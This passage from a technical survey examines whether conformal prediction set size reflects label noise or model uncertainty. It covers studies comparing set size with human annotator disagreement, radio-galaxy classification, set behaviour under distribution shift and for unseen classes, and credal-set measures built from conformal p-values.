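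Correia and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how tight their bounds are, because conditional entropy is hard to estimate. Zhang and Bates add that one-sided bounds do not show whether a reduction in set size is a sound measure of information. Their own two-sided bounds also concern only averages.

### Why the bound does not apply to one input

Even when a bound on an average holds, set size can rank individual inputs in exactly the wrong order. Suppose nine tenths of images are clear, and people label the remaining tenth "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. A badly trained classifier splits its probability evenly between the correct label and one wrong label on clear images, and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on ambiguous ones. The LAC scores of the true labels are then 0.5 for clear images and either 0.1 or 0.9 for ambiguous ones. With a 90% coverage target, the threshold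 is 0.5, so every clear image gets a set of two labels and every ambiguous image gets a set containing only "cat".

Every clear image gets a set of two labels, and every ambiguous image gets a set of one. The sets contain the true label 95% of the time, which meets the coverage requirement. The average conditional entropy is only 0.1 bits, well within the bound. But for an ambiguous image, the entropy is 1 bit while the logarithm of the set size is zero, so size does not bound the noise there. The theorem bounds aleatoric uncertainty only on average, and only with the additional terms in the formula, although Hagos and Lundström cite it as evidence that set size is an upper bound. Ruling out such cases would require something like conditional coverage, which conformal prediction does not guarantee.

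Average set sizes can mislead even when one compares groups of inputs. Gao and colleagues show that one group can have smaller sets on average merely because more of its members belong to an easy subgroup. For example, suppose 80% of group A is easy to classify and gets sets of two labels, while the other 20% is hard and gets sets of six. In group B, only 20% is easy and gets sets of one label, while the other 80% is hard and gets sets of five. Group A has the smaller average, 2.8 labels against 4.2, although group B has smaller sets for both easy and hard inputs.

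### Comparing set size with human disagreement

Testing the claim on individual inputs requires a separate measure of how noisy each label is. In a study presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, Hagos and Lundström used datasets in which several people had labelled each image. They counted the distinct labels each image received and treated a higher count as a sign of more aleatoric uncertainty.

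Hagos and Lundström used four datasets. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with about 50 annotators per image. MLRSNet contains satellite images in 46 categories, also with 50 annotators per image. FER+ contains faces, and about nine people labeled the emotion in each one. ImageNet-ReaL contains photographs in 1,000 categories, with five annotators per image. They trained eight networks from scratch on each dataset and built prediction sets with LAC, APS and RAPS. The coverage target was 90% for ImageNet-ReaL and 95% for the others.

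They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between set size and the number of distinct human labels, and between set size and softmax entropy. The correlation is 1 if the two measures put the images in the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the eight networks.

| Dataset | Images with two or more human labels | Average LAC set size | Correlation with number of human labels (all three methods) | Correlation with softmax entropy (LAC) | Correlation with softmax entropy (APS) |
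|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 56% | 1.04 | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| MLRSNet | 97% | 1.34 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| FER+ | 70% | 1.53 | 0.17 to 0.41 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 16% | 2.24 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.95 |

In all 96 combinations of network, dataset and method, set size correlated more strongly with softmax entropy than with the number of human labels. Set size therefore follows the classifier's confidence much more closely than it follows human disagreement. Some correlation with softmax entropy is almost inevitable, since both come from the same predicted probabilities.

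The average set sizes also fit poorly with the idea that set size measures noise. Annotators disagreed most often on MLRSNet and least often on ImageNet-ReaL, yet LAC sets were smaller on average for MLRSNet. This is partly due to the number of categories, but set size also varied a lot between networks on the same images. On ImageNet-ReaL, LAC sets averaged 2.99 labels with the least accurate network (72.5% accuracy) and 1.63 with the most accurate (79.6%). APS sets averaged 12.7 and 6.1 labels with the same two networks. The human labels were the same for both networks, so the larger sets were due to the weaker network.

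Hagos and Lundström tried to keep epistemic uncertainty out of the comparison by checking that the networks were well calibrated. The median calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was only 0.024. But good calibration cannot rule out epistemic uncertainty. A network that assigns 80% confidence to each image in a group and classifies 80% of them correctly is well calibrated for that group, even if people find every image obvious and more training would remove all the mistakes.

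### Where the link to human disagreement breaks

The weak correlations could arise because counting labels discards information in the probabilities, or because the probabilities never contained much information about human disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) helps to distinguish these explanations because it leaves out the conformal step. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained networks and compared softmax entropy with the entropy of the annotators' votes. The correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+.

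Hagos and Lundström also compared set size with vote entropy on these two datasets. The better method on each dataset gave 0.23 to 0.27 on CIFAR-10H (APS) and 0.40 to 0.46 on FER+ (LAC). The two studies used different networks, so small differences between their numbers mean little. Most of the link to human disagreement is already missing from the probabilities, and converting them into sets seems to lose relatively little more.

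Singh and Pakrashi attribute this to training on a single label per image. If 60% of people would call an image a cat and 40% a dog, its majority label is "cat", and a network that learned such labels perfectly would give "cat" a probability of 1. On CIFAR-10H, all eight of their networks chose the same label for 78% of the images on which annotators disagreed. A network may still learn some of the ambiguity, because similar ambiguous images can have different majority labels. This could be one reason the correlations were higher on FER+, where annotators disagreed more.

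### How well annotators' labels measure noise

The weak correlations are evidence against set size only to the extent that the human labels measure aleatoric uncertainty well, and on MLRSNet they probably do not. One satellite image received the labels "airplane", "airport", "buildings", "cars", "pavement" and "trees", all of which can be correct at once. The number of labels then reflects how many things the image shows, which need not make the dataset's single test label random. ImageNet-ReaL has a similar problem, because its annotators judged whether each of up to eight candidate labels was present. The near-zero correlations on MLRSNet are therefore the study's weakest evidence against set size, even though they look like the strongest.

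Stray answers inflate the number of distinct labels per image on CIFAR-10H. An image that 49 people call a cat and one person calls a dog has two distinct labels, the same number as an image that splits the annotators evenly between cat and dog. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), which introduced the dataset, describes 2,571 online participants who each sorted 200 images as quickly and accurately as possible. It excluded only the 14 who scored below 75% on obvious test images. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being a mistake, about 40% of unambiguous images would receive at least one wrong label from 51 annotators.

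Other work on the dataset suggests that most of the disagreement is slight. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) puts the average label uncertainty at 4.6%. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) found only 886 images with a vote entropy of at least 0.25, whereas more than 5,000 have two or more labels. Vote entropy gives a stray answer less weight than the label count does, but Hagos and Lundström's correlations hardly improved when they used it. This is not conclusive, because a rank correlation still ranks an image with one stray vote above an image with none. Comparing only the few hundred most ambiguous images with an equal number of unanimous ones would be more informative.

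LAC's results on CIFAR-10H are also limited because its sets there average only 1.04 labels. If 4% of sets have two labels and the rest have one, set size can only divide the images into a small group and a very large one. Even if those 4% were exactly the most ambiguous images, the rank correlation between set size and a measure without ties would be about 0.34. LAC's correlations with softmax entropy are therefore close to the maximum possible, reaching 0.39 for a network with slightly larger sets. Its correlations with the number of human labels are well below that maximum, at 0.02 to 0.15.

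Small set sizes cannot explain why APS correlated weakly with human labels. Its sets averaged 1.34 labels on CIFAR-10H, which would allow a correlation of about 0.8 if every set had one or two labels, but the highest correlation was 0.26. The error level may still have contributed, because Hagos and Lundström chose it from four candidates to minimise the ratio of average set size to coverage, which favours small sets with few distinct sizes. Continuous summaries of the conformal output, such as those of Chau and colleagues, avoid most ties.

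Hagos and Lundström also left empty sets out of the correlations. This removed the images the classifier was least confident about, but including their sets as size zero would have ranked those images as the most certain. The exclusion affects only LAC, though, and APS gave weak correlations with no sets excluded.

### Radio galaxies with ambiguous labels

A second test accounts for ambiguous labels during calibration. Ordinary calibration uses one label per example, often the majority vote when annotators disagree about an image. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) uses a simulated dataset to show that the resulting sets can contain the true label much less often than intended. To correct this, the paper proposes Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which draws many labels for each calibration example in proportion to the annotators' votes. If three of five annotators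 choose a class, about 60% of the draws for that example have that label.

*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* applies this method to 1,256 images of radio galaxies, which astronomers sort into three classes. FRI galaxies have lobes that fade with distance from the centre, FRII galaxies have bright spots in well-defined lobes, and hybrids have one side of each kind. Eight annotators supplied 4,641 labels. Including the dataset's original labels, each image had an average of 4.7. The network was pretrained on about 100,000 unlabelled images, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on majority votes. It correctly classified 92% of the confidently labelled test images and 76% of the uncertain ones.

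The researchers drew 100 labels for each calibration image to make 100 versions of the calibration set. For each candidate label, they computed a p-value in every version and kept the largest, because averaging the p-values would have weakened the coverage guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. At a coverage target of 87%, set size had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of the annotators' labels and 0.15 with the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. A continuous measure, based on the coverage level at which a set grows from one label to two, gave correlations of 0.26 and 0.21.

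These are Pearson correlations, so they are not strictly comparable with rank correlations, but they agree with Hagos and Lundström's finding that set size is only weakly related to human disagreement. The paper interprets the low agreement with the Bayesian network as a sign that the two methods capture different kinds of uncertainty, and argues that conformal sets reflect the ambiguity of the labels. The results provide little support for this interpretation. The test set has only about 157 images, so a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.44. The Bayesian network was also a different model, and its predictive entropy combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

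Several annotators said they chose FRII when the resolution was too low to tell, so some of the most ambiguous galaxies received unanimous labels. According to the paper, this could have made the sets too small and violated the coverage guarantee.

Set size was also very sensitive to the coverage target. At 84%, almost every set contained one label. At 85%, many contained two or three, and some grew directly from one to three. The galaxies were no more ambiguous at the higher target, so a set of two or three labels does not correspond to a fixed amount of noise. The researchers attribute the jump to the small dataset and to the annotators' habit of defaulting to FRII, which produced many nearly identical scores.

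Monte Carlo calibration also cannot change which galaxies look most uncertain. Keeping the largest p-value is equivalent to using the largest of the 100 thresholds, so the same threshold still applies to every galaxy. More disagreement among the annotators can raise that threshold and enlarge sets everywhere, but a clear galaxy and an ambiguous one with the same predicted probabilities still get the same set. Making sets larger specifically where people disagree requires changing those probabilities, for example by training the network on the full distribution of votes.

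## What happens to set size on unfamiliar inputs

The coverage guarantee and the tests described so far assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. A deployed model also receives inputs from elsewhere, such as photographs from a different camera or objects that belong to none of its classes. Epistemic uncertainty tends to be highest on such inputs, so a good measure of it should increase. Set size sometimes increases, but it can also stay the same or fall to zero, depending on the model and the score.

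### Ambiguous labels and unusual inputs

An input's label can be ambiguous, which depends on p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. The input itself can also be unusual, which depends on p(x), the density of such inputs. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

Dividing by p(x) makes the label probabilities add up to one at every input, however rare. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) point out in *Cautious Deep Learning* that the result no longer depends on how likely the input was.

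Suppose two equally common classes have one feature, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes and has mean 0 in class A and mean 3 in class B. At x = 1.5, inputs are fairly common but the two classes are equally probable. At x = 10, far from nearly all the data, both densities are tiny, but class A's is about a hundred billion times smaller than class B's, so the probability of B is almost exactly 1. With a 95% target, LAC returns {A, B} at x = 1.5 and {B} at x = 10.

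These probabilities are calculated correctly. An input at x = 10 would almost certainly be B if it came from one of the two classes. But the calculation assumes that it did, and that assumption is doubtful.

Fitted classifiers behave similarly. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, trained a logistic regression on two classes and applied it to points far from both. It assigned most of them to the first class with high confidence. Hechtlinger and colleagues trained two standard classifiers on measurements of iris flowers. One assigned almost all of the space without data to a single species, while the other divided that space quite differently, and both gave probabilities near one there. Far from the data, the prediction can depend more on the choice of classifier than on patterns in the flower measurements.

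### Why coverage lapses

Calibration sets the threshold q using only true answers from the calibration source. Coverage on a new source is the probability that a true answer from that source scores at most q, and calibration does not bound this probability. If a network often assigns high probability to the wrong label for blurred photographs, many true labels will score above q and be left out of the prediction sets.

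No prediction set can be correct when an input belongs to none of the model's classes. For example, if a classifier's only labels are cat, dog, horse and bird, even a set of all four is wrong for a picture of a tractor. The user might still see from a large set that something is wrong, but the set will be large only if the model's probabilities are spread out.

### How size responds to different predictions

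The table below lists four predictions that a network might make for the tractor. It uses the earlier thresholds, a LAC probability cut-off of 0.30 and an APS threshold of 0.95.

| Predicted probabilities | LAC set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10) | 2 | 3 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 3 |

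With K labels, LAC returns an empty set for a completely flat prediction whenever the cut-off is above 1/K, which is only 0.001 when there are 1,000 classes. As with the nearly flat prediction earlier, a highly uncertain prediction then gets the smallest possible set. Hechtlinger and colleagues object that inputs with flat predictions are exactly those for which a set-valued method should return every label.

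Under this basic version of APS, the set is empty for the opposite reason, because the top label's score is its own probability, 0.97, which is already above the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates's rule, which never returns an empty set, would give a set of one label in the first row and four in the last.

For numerical answers, plain residual intervals have the same width on every input, including unfamiliar ones. Scaled residuals and conformalised quantile regression give intervals of varying width, but far from the data the width depends on how the fitted spread or quantiles happen to extrapolate. Some newer scores add an estimate of model uncertainty, which widens intervals where data are sparse.

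### Set sizes on shifted versions of ImageNet

In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated networks trained on ImageNet, using half of the ordinary ImageNet validation images and a 90% coverage target. They then applied each network's threshold to images from other sources, including ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. The results below are for a ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network) and two larger transformers.

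| Network | LAC size, ordinary images | LAC size, ImageNet-R | LAC coverage, ImageNet-R | APS size, ordinary images | APS size, ImageNet-R | APS coverage, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.05 | 3.37 | 50% | 9.06 | 26.55 | 71% |
| DeiT-B | 1.24 | 1.01 | 55% | 11.59 | 43.12 | 81% |
| ViT-B | 1.19 | 0.95 | 58% | 4.64 | 27.47 | 84% |

On the shifted datasets, coverage usually fell below the target, while average set size usually rose. Kasa and Taylor take the larger sets as a sign of greater model uncertainty and consider them desirable on out-of-distribution images.

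But the LAC sets of both transformers shrank on ImageNet-R, even though they missed the true label more than 40% of the time. ViT-B's LAC sets averaged less than one label, so at least 5% of them were empty. Its APS sets for the same images grew almost sixfold. Flatter predicted probabilities would explain both changes, because fewer labels would pass the LAC cut-off and APS would need more labels to reach its required total probability.

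Set size can also stay almost the same while coverage falls sharply. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ViT-B's LAC sets averaged 1.20 labels on these photographs, compared with 1.19 on ordinary images, but coverage fell to 49%.

A larger set on a shifted image can come from aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. Kasa and Taylor also tested ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ordinary photographs. Heavy blur removes details that distinguish one breed of dog from another, so it can make the label more ambiguous even for a perfect model. In one case, when the images had reduced contrast, DeiT-B's average APS set grew from 11.6 to 216 labels, which more than made up for the shift and raised coverage to 98%.

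*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests ways to restore coverage on data like these, again with a pretrained ResNet-50, using ImageNet-R and three types of image corruption at five severities. Its proposed method reaches the coverage target, but with very large sets. All the methods it compares apply a threshold to a fixed score. Loosening that threshold adds labels to the sets for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it can restore average coverage without making set size better at identifying unfamiliar inputs.

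*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) presents methods that reach 90% coverage on mixtures of ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and give larger sets to images with lower estimated reliability.

### Classes withheld from training

A corrupted photograph of a dog still has a correct label. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute event, Alan Fern presented experiments with objects from unknown classes, for which none of the available labels is correct. In *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, Fern and Dietterich regard the empty set as the only reasonable output for such an object, and they tested how often conformal predictors return it.

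The first test used random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, trained on medical and image data with one class withheld. A label's nonconformity score was the share of trees that did not vote for it. The conformal predictor then received only examples of the withheld class. The second test used a network trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles and gave it small graphics from the computer game *NetHack*.

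Both kinds of model gave small sets on familiar classes with little training or calibration data. In all but one case, they almost never abstained on the new classes. Fern and Dietterich conclude that standard conformal prediction is not sufficient for such open worlds, and suggest first diverting unusual inputs with an anomaly detector. The one exception shows that a vote-based score can sometimes lead to abstention on a new class, but a user would not know in advance whether theirs was such a case.

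### Credibility and the two kinds of rejection

An input's credibility is its largest conformal p-value over all labels. Low credibility means that no label fits the input well relative to the calibration data, and researchers often use it as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. The prediction set is empty exactly when credibility is at most α.

A rule that flags every input with credibility of 0.1 or less will flag at most 10% of familiar inputs on average. This is because credibility is never smaller than the true label's p-value, and for exchangeable data that p-value is at most α with probability at most α. There is no such guarantee for how many unfamiliar inputs the rule catches.

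With LAC scores, credibility is only a rescaling of the top predicted probability. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scores, the flat prediction (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) gives every label a score of 0.75. Only one calibration score is at least that large, so credibility is 2/20 = 0.10 and the set is empty. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the top label's score is 0.03. If all the calibration scores are larger, credibility reaches its maximum of 1, even for an unfamiliar input such as a tractor.

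In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for two-label problems in which the classifier answers only when the prediction set contains exactly one label. An empty set leads to a "novelty rejection", meant for inputs from regions with little or no training data. A set containing both labels leads to an "ambiguity rejection", meant for inputs where the classes overlap.

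They also derive the error rate of the answers that remain. An empty set is always wrong and a set of both labels is always right, so all other errors must fall on the single-label sets. In the ideal setting where the total error rate is exactly α, the error rate among single labels is

(α − P(empty)) / P(single).

With α = 0.1, 4% empty sets and 80% single labels, the error rate among single-label sets is 0.06/0.80, or 7.5%. This result does not depend on the reasons for the rejections. Two-label sets are called ambiguity rejections and empty sets novelty rejections, but these names can be misleading. Suppose LAC applies one probability cut-off c to both labels. If c is below 0.5, at least one label always reaches it, so no set can be empty. If c is above 0.5, at most one label can reach it, so no set can contain both. An input with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) is therefore an ambiguity rejection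 at c = 0.45 and a novelty rejection at c = 0.55. Raising α can move the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.55 without any change in the input.

The names fit better in one of the paper's examples, where the score is the distance from an input to the nearest example with the candidate label. An empty set then means that the input is unusually far from the examples of both classes. But Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues drew the training and test examples from the same datasets in every experiment, so they did not test whether empty sets indicate unfamiliar inputs.

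### Sets built from the density of each class

Hechtlinger and colleagues designed a method in which empty sets are meant to signal unfamiliar inputs. It estimates p(x | y), the density of inputs within each class, instead of p(y | x). Each class gets its own cut-off, chosen so that a share 1 − α of held-out examples of that class have a higher density. The prediction set contains every class whose density at the new input reaches its cut-off.

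In the example with two normal classes and α = 0.05, the prediction set includes A for inputs between −1.96 and 1.96, and B for inputs between 1.04 and 4.96. The input x = 1.5 again gets {A, B}, but x = 10 now gets an empty set, where LAC gave {B}. Large sets indicate ambiguity between the known classes and empty sets indicate distance from all of them, so the two kinds of uncertainty now produce different set sizes.

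For ImageNet, Hechtlinger and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn each image into 2,048 numbers and estimated one density per class. With α = 0.01, their method returned empty sets for all 100 images of random noise they tested. This is limited evidence for using densities, because LAC with a cut-off of 0.30 would probably have returned mostly empty sets too. Inception-v4, a standard network, gave its top class an average probability of only 0.08 on the noise images.

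In a harder test with eleven abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock, Inception-v4 gave seven of them a probability above 0.5 for a class such as "coil", "ant" or "poncho", so LAC with the same cut-off would have labelled those seven. The density method gave all eleven an empty set, but at α = 0.5, where about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet images also got empty sets.

Their experiment with faces had less clear results. A network that classified gender with 96% accuracy on one collection of celebrity photographs was only 58% accurate on another with more varied poses. When densities were estimated from the network's features, many of the new faces received both labels at a high coverage target and neither label at a low one. The shift could therefore appear as ambiguity or as novelty, depending on the coverage target.

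Densities also don't give more weight to the features that distinguish one class from another. Guan and Tibshirani give an example with ten features, only one of which separates the two classes. The other nine contribute most of the density but no information about the label, so many inputs that are easy to classify get both labels, even with the true densities.

### Comparing known classes with the new inputs

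Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimised prediction sets), keeps the contrast between classes by using unlabelled new inputs.

1. Split the labelled examples and the unlabelled pool into two halves each.
2. For each class, use the first halves to train a classifier that distinguishes examples of that class from inputs in the pool.
3. Apply this classifier to the class's examples in the second half, and choose a cut-off that at least 1 − α of them reach.
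4. Give each pool input in the second half every class whose cut-off it reaches. Then swap the halves and repeat.

The classifier for class k estimates fₖ(x) / (fₖ(x) + f_new(x)), where fₖ is the density of class k and f_new is the density of the pool. If the pool contains a new kind of object, such objects are common in the pool but rare in every known class. Their ratio is therefore low for every class, so their prediction set is empty.

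Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with two other conformal methods in a simulation with ten features. The two known classes differed in the first feature, and the outliers, which made up a third of the test inputs, were shifted in the second. One of the comparison methods used each class's density, and the other used the ratio of that density to the overall training density, which ranks inputs in the same order as p(y | x).

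| Method | Outliers with an empty set | Known-class inputs with only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio equivalent to p(y \| x) | 20% | 94% |
| Class densities | 46% | 57% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

All three methods had coverage of 94% to 97% on the known classes, so measuring coverage or accuracy on those classes would not have revealed that one method missed four fifths of the outliers.

When Guan and Tibshirani trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested on all ten, BCOPS again detected the unseen digits best, but this time the method based on p(y | x) did better than the one based on densities. They suggest that the features that separate the known digits also happened to separate them from the new ones. A classifier's probabilities can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs, depending on the data.

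BCOPS did especially well on a dataset of network connections. The training data contained normal connections and two types of attack. The test data also contained new types of attack, which made up about 3.5% of the total. An ordinary random forest classified more than half of the new attacks as normal. BCOPS returned an empty set for 97.3% of them and assigned the correct label to 99.94% of connections from the known classes.

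BCOPS's coverage guarantee applies only to the known classes. It assumes that each of these classes looks the same in the new data, although their proportions may change. Photographing a known class with a different camera would break this assumption. BCOPS also needs a pool of new inputs, so it cannot produce a prediction set for a single input as it arrives. Guan and Tibshirani leave that case to future work.

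### Testing the input without a label

A more direct approach tests whether the input is unusual without considering its label. The score s(x) comes from an outlier detector, a model that measures how far an input is from a set of reference examples. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) computes the conformal p-value as before, but compares s(x) with the scores of reference examples that were not used to train the detector. Flagging inputs whose p-value is at most α falsely flags at most a fraction α of ordinary inputs, however poor the detector. As with credibility, only the false-alarm rate is guaranteed, and a poor detector will miss most outliers.

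Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when there are many inputs. If 10 of 10,000 transactions are fraudulent, testing each one at α = 0.05 produces about 500 false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, therefore study how to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ordinary. The p-values depend on one another because they all use the same reference examples. They prove that this dependence is positive and that the false discovery rate can still be controlled, on average over reference sets.

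The reference examples also need to be ordinary. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reference transactions are unnoticed frauds, and that their scores are higher than those of all the legitimate ones. A new fraud that scores in the middle of these 30 has a p-value of 16/1,001, or about 0.016, so a test at α = 0.01 doesn't flag it. With the 30 frauds removed, its p-value would be 1/971, or about 0.001, and the test would flag it. Bashari and colleagues found in nine real datasets that contamination usually made the test too cautious, so it raised fewer false alarms than allowed but also detected fewer outliers. They propose checking the highest-scoring reference examples by hand and removing only the confirmed outliers.

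An outlier test doesn't identify which labels are plausible, so it complements a prediction set but cannot replace it. Some tools already report both. *ProQSAR*, for example, describes software that predicts the properties of molecules. For each molecule, the software computes a conformal set or interval and, separately, a novelty score based on the training molecules.

### New labels from a familiar source

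An input can have a new label even when it comes from the same source as earlier data. For example, a face recognition system may receive a photograph of a stranger even if all its photographs come from the same entrance. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, assuming that the data are exchangeable but that the list of possible labels is unknown and perhaps infinite.

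Ordinary conformal sets can contain only labels that have already appeared, so their coverage cannot exceed the probability that a new input has one of those labels. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, half of new inputs have a label that hasn't appeared before, even after 100 observations, so coverage is at most 50% even though the target is 90% and the data are exchangeable.

Their solution adds a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when it is needed, they use an old idea from ecology, where the number of species seen exactly once indicates how many remain unseen. In its simplest form, the p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new is

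(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1),

where M₁ is the number of labels that have appeared exactly once among n observations. With 1,000 photographs and 150 people who appear once, it is about 0.15, which is too high to rule out a stranger at an error level of 0.05. With 20 such people, it is about 0.02 and the joker can be left out. A more powerful version also uses the features of the new photograph. Another test asks whether the label is one of those already seen. If this test rejects and the test for a new label does not, the set contains only the joker.

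Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities with an 80% coverage target. When few photographs were available and strangers were common, ordinary conformal sets fell short of the target, but sets with jokers met it. The joker also makes the output easier to interpret than size alone. A set with one name and a joker is the same size as a set with two names, but only the first indicates that the person may be a stranger.

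### What an empty set is evidence of

An empty set never contains the true answer, so for exchangeable data at most a share α of sets can be empty on average, whichever score is used. If 300 of 1,000 new inputs get empty sets at α = 0.1, and the calibration set was reasonably large, the new inputs almost certainly differ from the calibration data. Inputs can also differ without producing many empty sets. Fern and Dietterich's classifiers almost never abstained on most of the classes they had not seen.

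For a single input, the meaning of an empty set depends on the score. Under LAC, it means that no label was probable enough, which could happen with an ordinary but blurred photograph. Under the basic version of APS, it can mean that one label was extremely probable. An empty set is evidence that the input is unusual only when the score is based on densities, distances or a comparison with new inputs.

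When novel inputs are rare, most empty sets may come from familiar inputs, even if a method gives empty sets to novel inputs far more often. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and a method gives empty sets to 84% of novel inputs and 4% of familiar ones. Fewer than one in five empty sets would then come from a novel input.

Unusual inputs often have high epistemic uncertainty, but familiar inputs can have it too. A density-based method can distinguish the two coins from earlier, which LAC could not. It returns {heads, tails} for the coin with 10,000 tosses and an empty set for the coin that never appeared in training. The empty set can indicate that the model had little data near an input. In the world with an unused feature, however, all of the uncertainty comes from the model's error, and no test of x would flag the inputs because the model had plenty of data like them.

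## Using all the conformal p-values instead of the set size

A prediction set shows which labels have p-values above the error level, but not how far each p-value is from that level. Suppose two inputs have three candidate labels each, and a calibration set of 99 examples gives the following p-values.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Set at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | {1, 2} |
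| Input B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.04 | {1, 2} |

The two sets are identical, but label 2 is a weak candidate for input A and a strong one for input B. *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the whole list of p-values to capture this difference. The method converts the list into a credal set and measures how much its members disagree. The first version, from February 2026, treated this disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty because credal sets usually represent ignorance. A later version, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, kept the method but dropped that interpretation.

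### Turning p-values into a credal set

The construction comes from the statisticians Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin and has two steps.

1. Raise the largest p-value to 1 and leave the others unchanged.
2. Admit every distribution P that gives each group of labels A a probability no greater than the largest p-value in the group, so that P(A) ≤ max π(y) over the labels y in A.

The first step is needed because the bound also applies to the group of all labels, which always has probability 1. If the largest p-value stayed at 0.80, no distribution would satisfy the bound.

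For input A, label 3 has a probability of at most 0.02, and labels 2 and 3 together have a probability of at most 0.10, so label 1 has a probability between 0.90 and 1. For input B, labels 2 and 3 together have a probability of at most 0.70, so label 1 has a probability between 0.30 and 1.

The credal set contains all the information in the prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) proved that, for full conformal prediction, the prediction set is the smallest set of labels to which every member of the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. For input A and α = 0.05, every member gives at least 0.98 to {1, 2}, but some give only 0.90 to {1}, so the prediction set is {1, 2}. Chau and colleagues proved the same result for split conformal prediction. The one exception is an empty prediction set, because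 raising the largest p-value adds the top label to it.

A credal set can also be used to calculate quantities that a prediction set does not determine. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (Caprio, 2025) mentions the range of probabilities for a statement and the worst expected loss of an action. Suppose that acting on label 1 leads to a loss of 10 units if the label is wrong. The worst expected loss is then 1 unit for input A and 7 units for input B, although the two prediction sets are the same.

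These answers are reliable only if the true distribution belongs to the credal set, which the coverage guarantee does not ensure. Caprio and colleagues conclude that it does belong in a setting without input features, but the guaranteed coverage is an average over calibration sets. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, about 42% of calibration sets give prediction sets with less than 90% coverage, and the true distribution is then outside the credal set. With features, the problem can be much worse. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scores, the prediction (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) for a picture of a tractor gives each of the last three labels a p-value of 0.05. Every distribution in the credal set then gives the top label a probability of at least 0.95, although that label is certainly wrong.

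Raising the largest p-value to 1 also discards information. With the same 19 scores, the nearly flat prediction (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) gives all four labels a p-value of 0.10, and LAC returns an empty set at α = 0.1. Raising one of these p-values to 1 changes the list to (1, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), so the credal set gives that label a probability of at least 0.90. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that their method can no longer use empty sets to signal extreme uncertainty. In this example, the method also makes a very uncertain prediction look fairly certain.

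### Three measures of disagreement

After the first step, the p-values in decreasing order are π₁ = 1 ≥ π₂ ≥ … ≥ π_K, and we set π_{K+1} = 0. The simplest measure that Chau and colleagues use is π₂, the second-largest p-value. They prove that it equals the greatest distance between any two members of the credal set, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same group of labels. For input A, the greatest distance is 0.10, which is the distance between the members (1, 0, 0) and (0.90, 0.10, 0).

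The second measure is the generalised Hartley nonspecificity,

GH = Σ (π_j − π_{j+1}) log₂ j, summed over j = 1, …, K.

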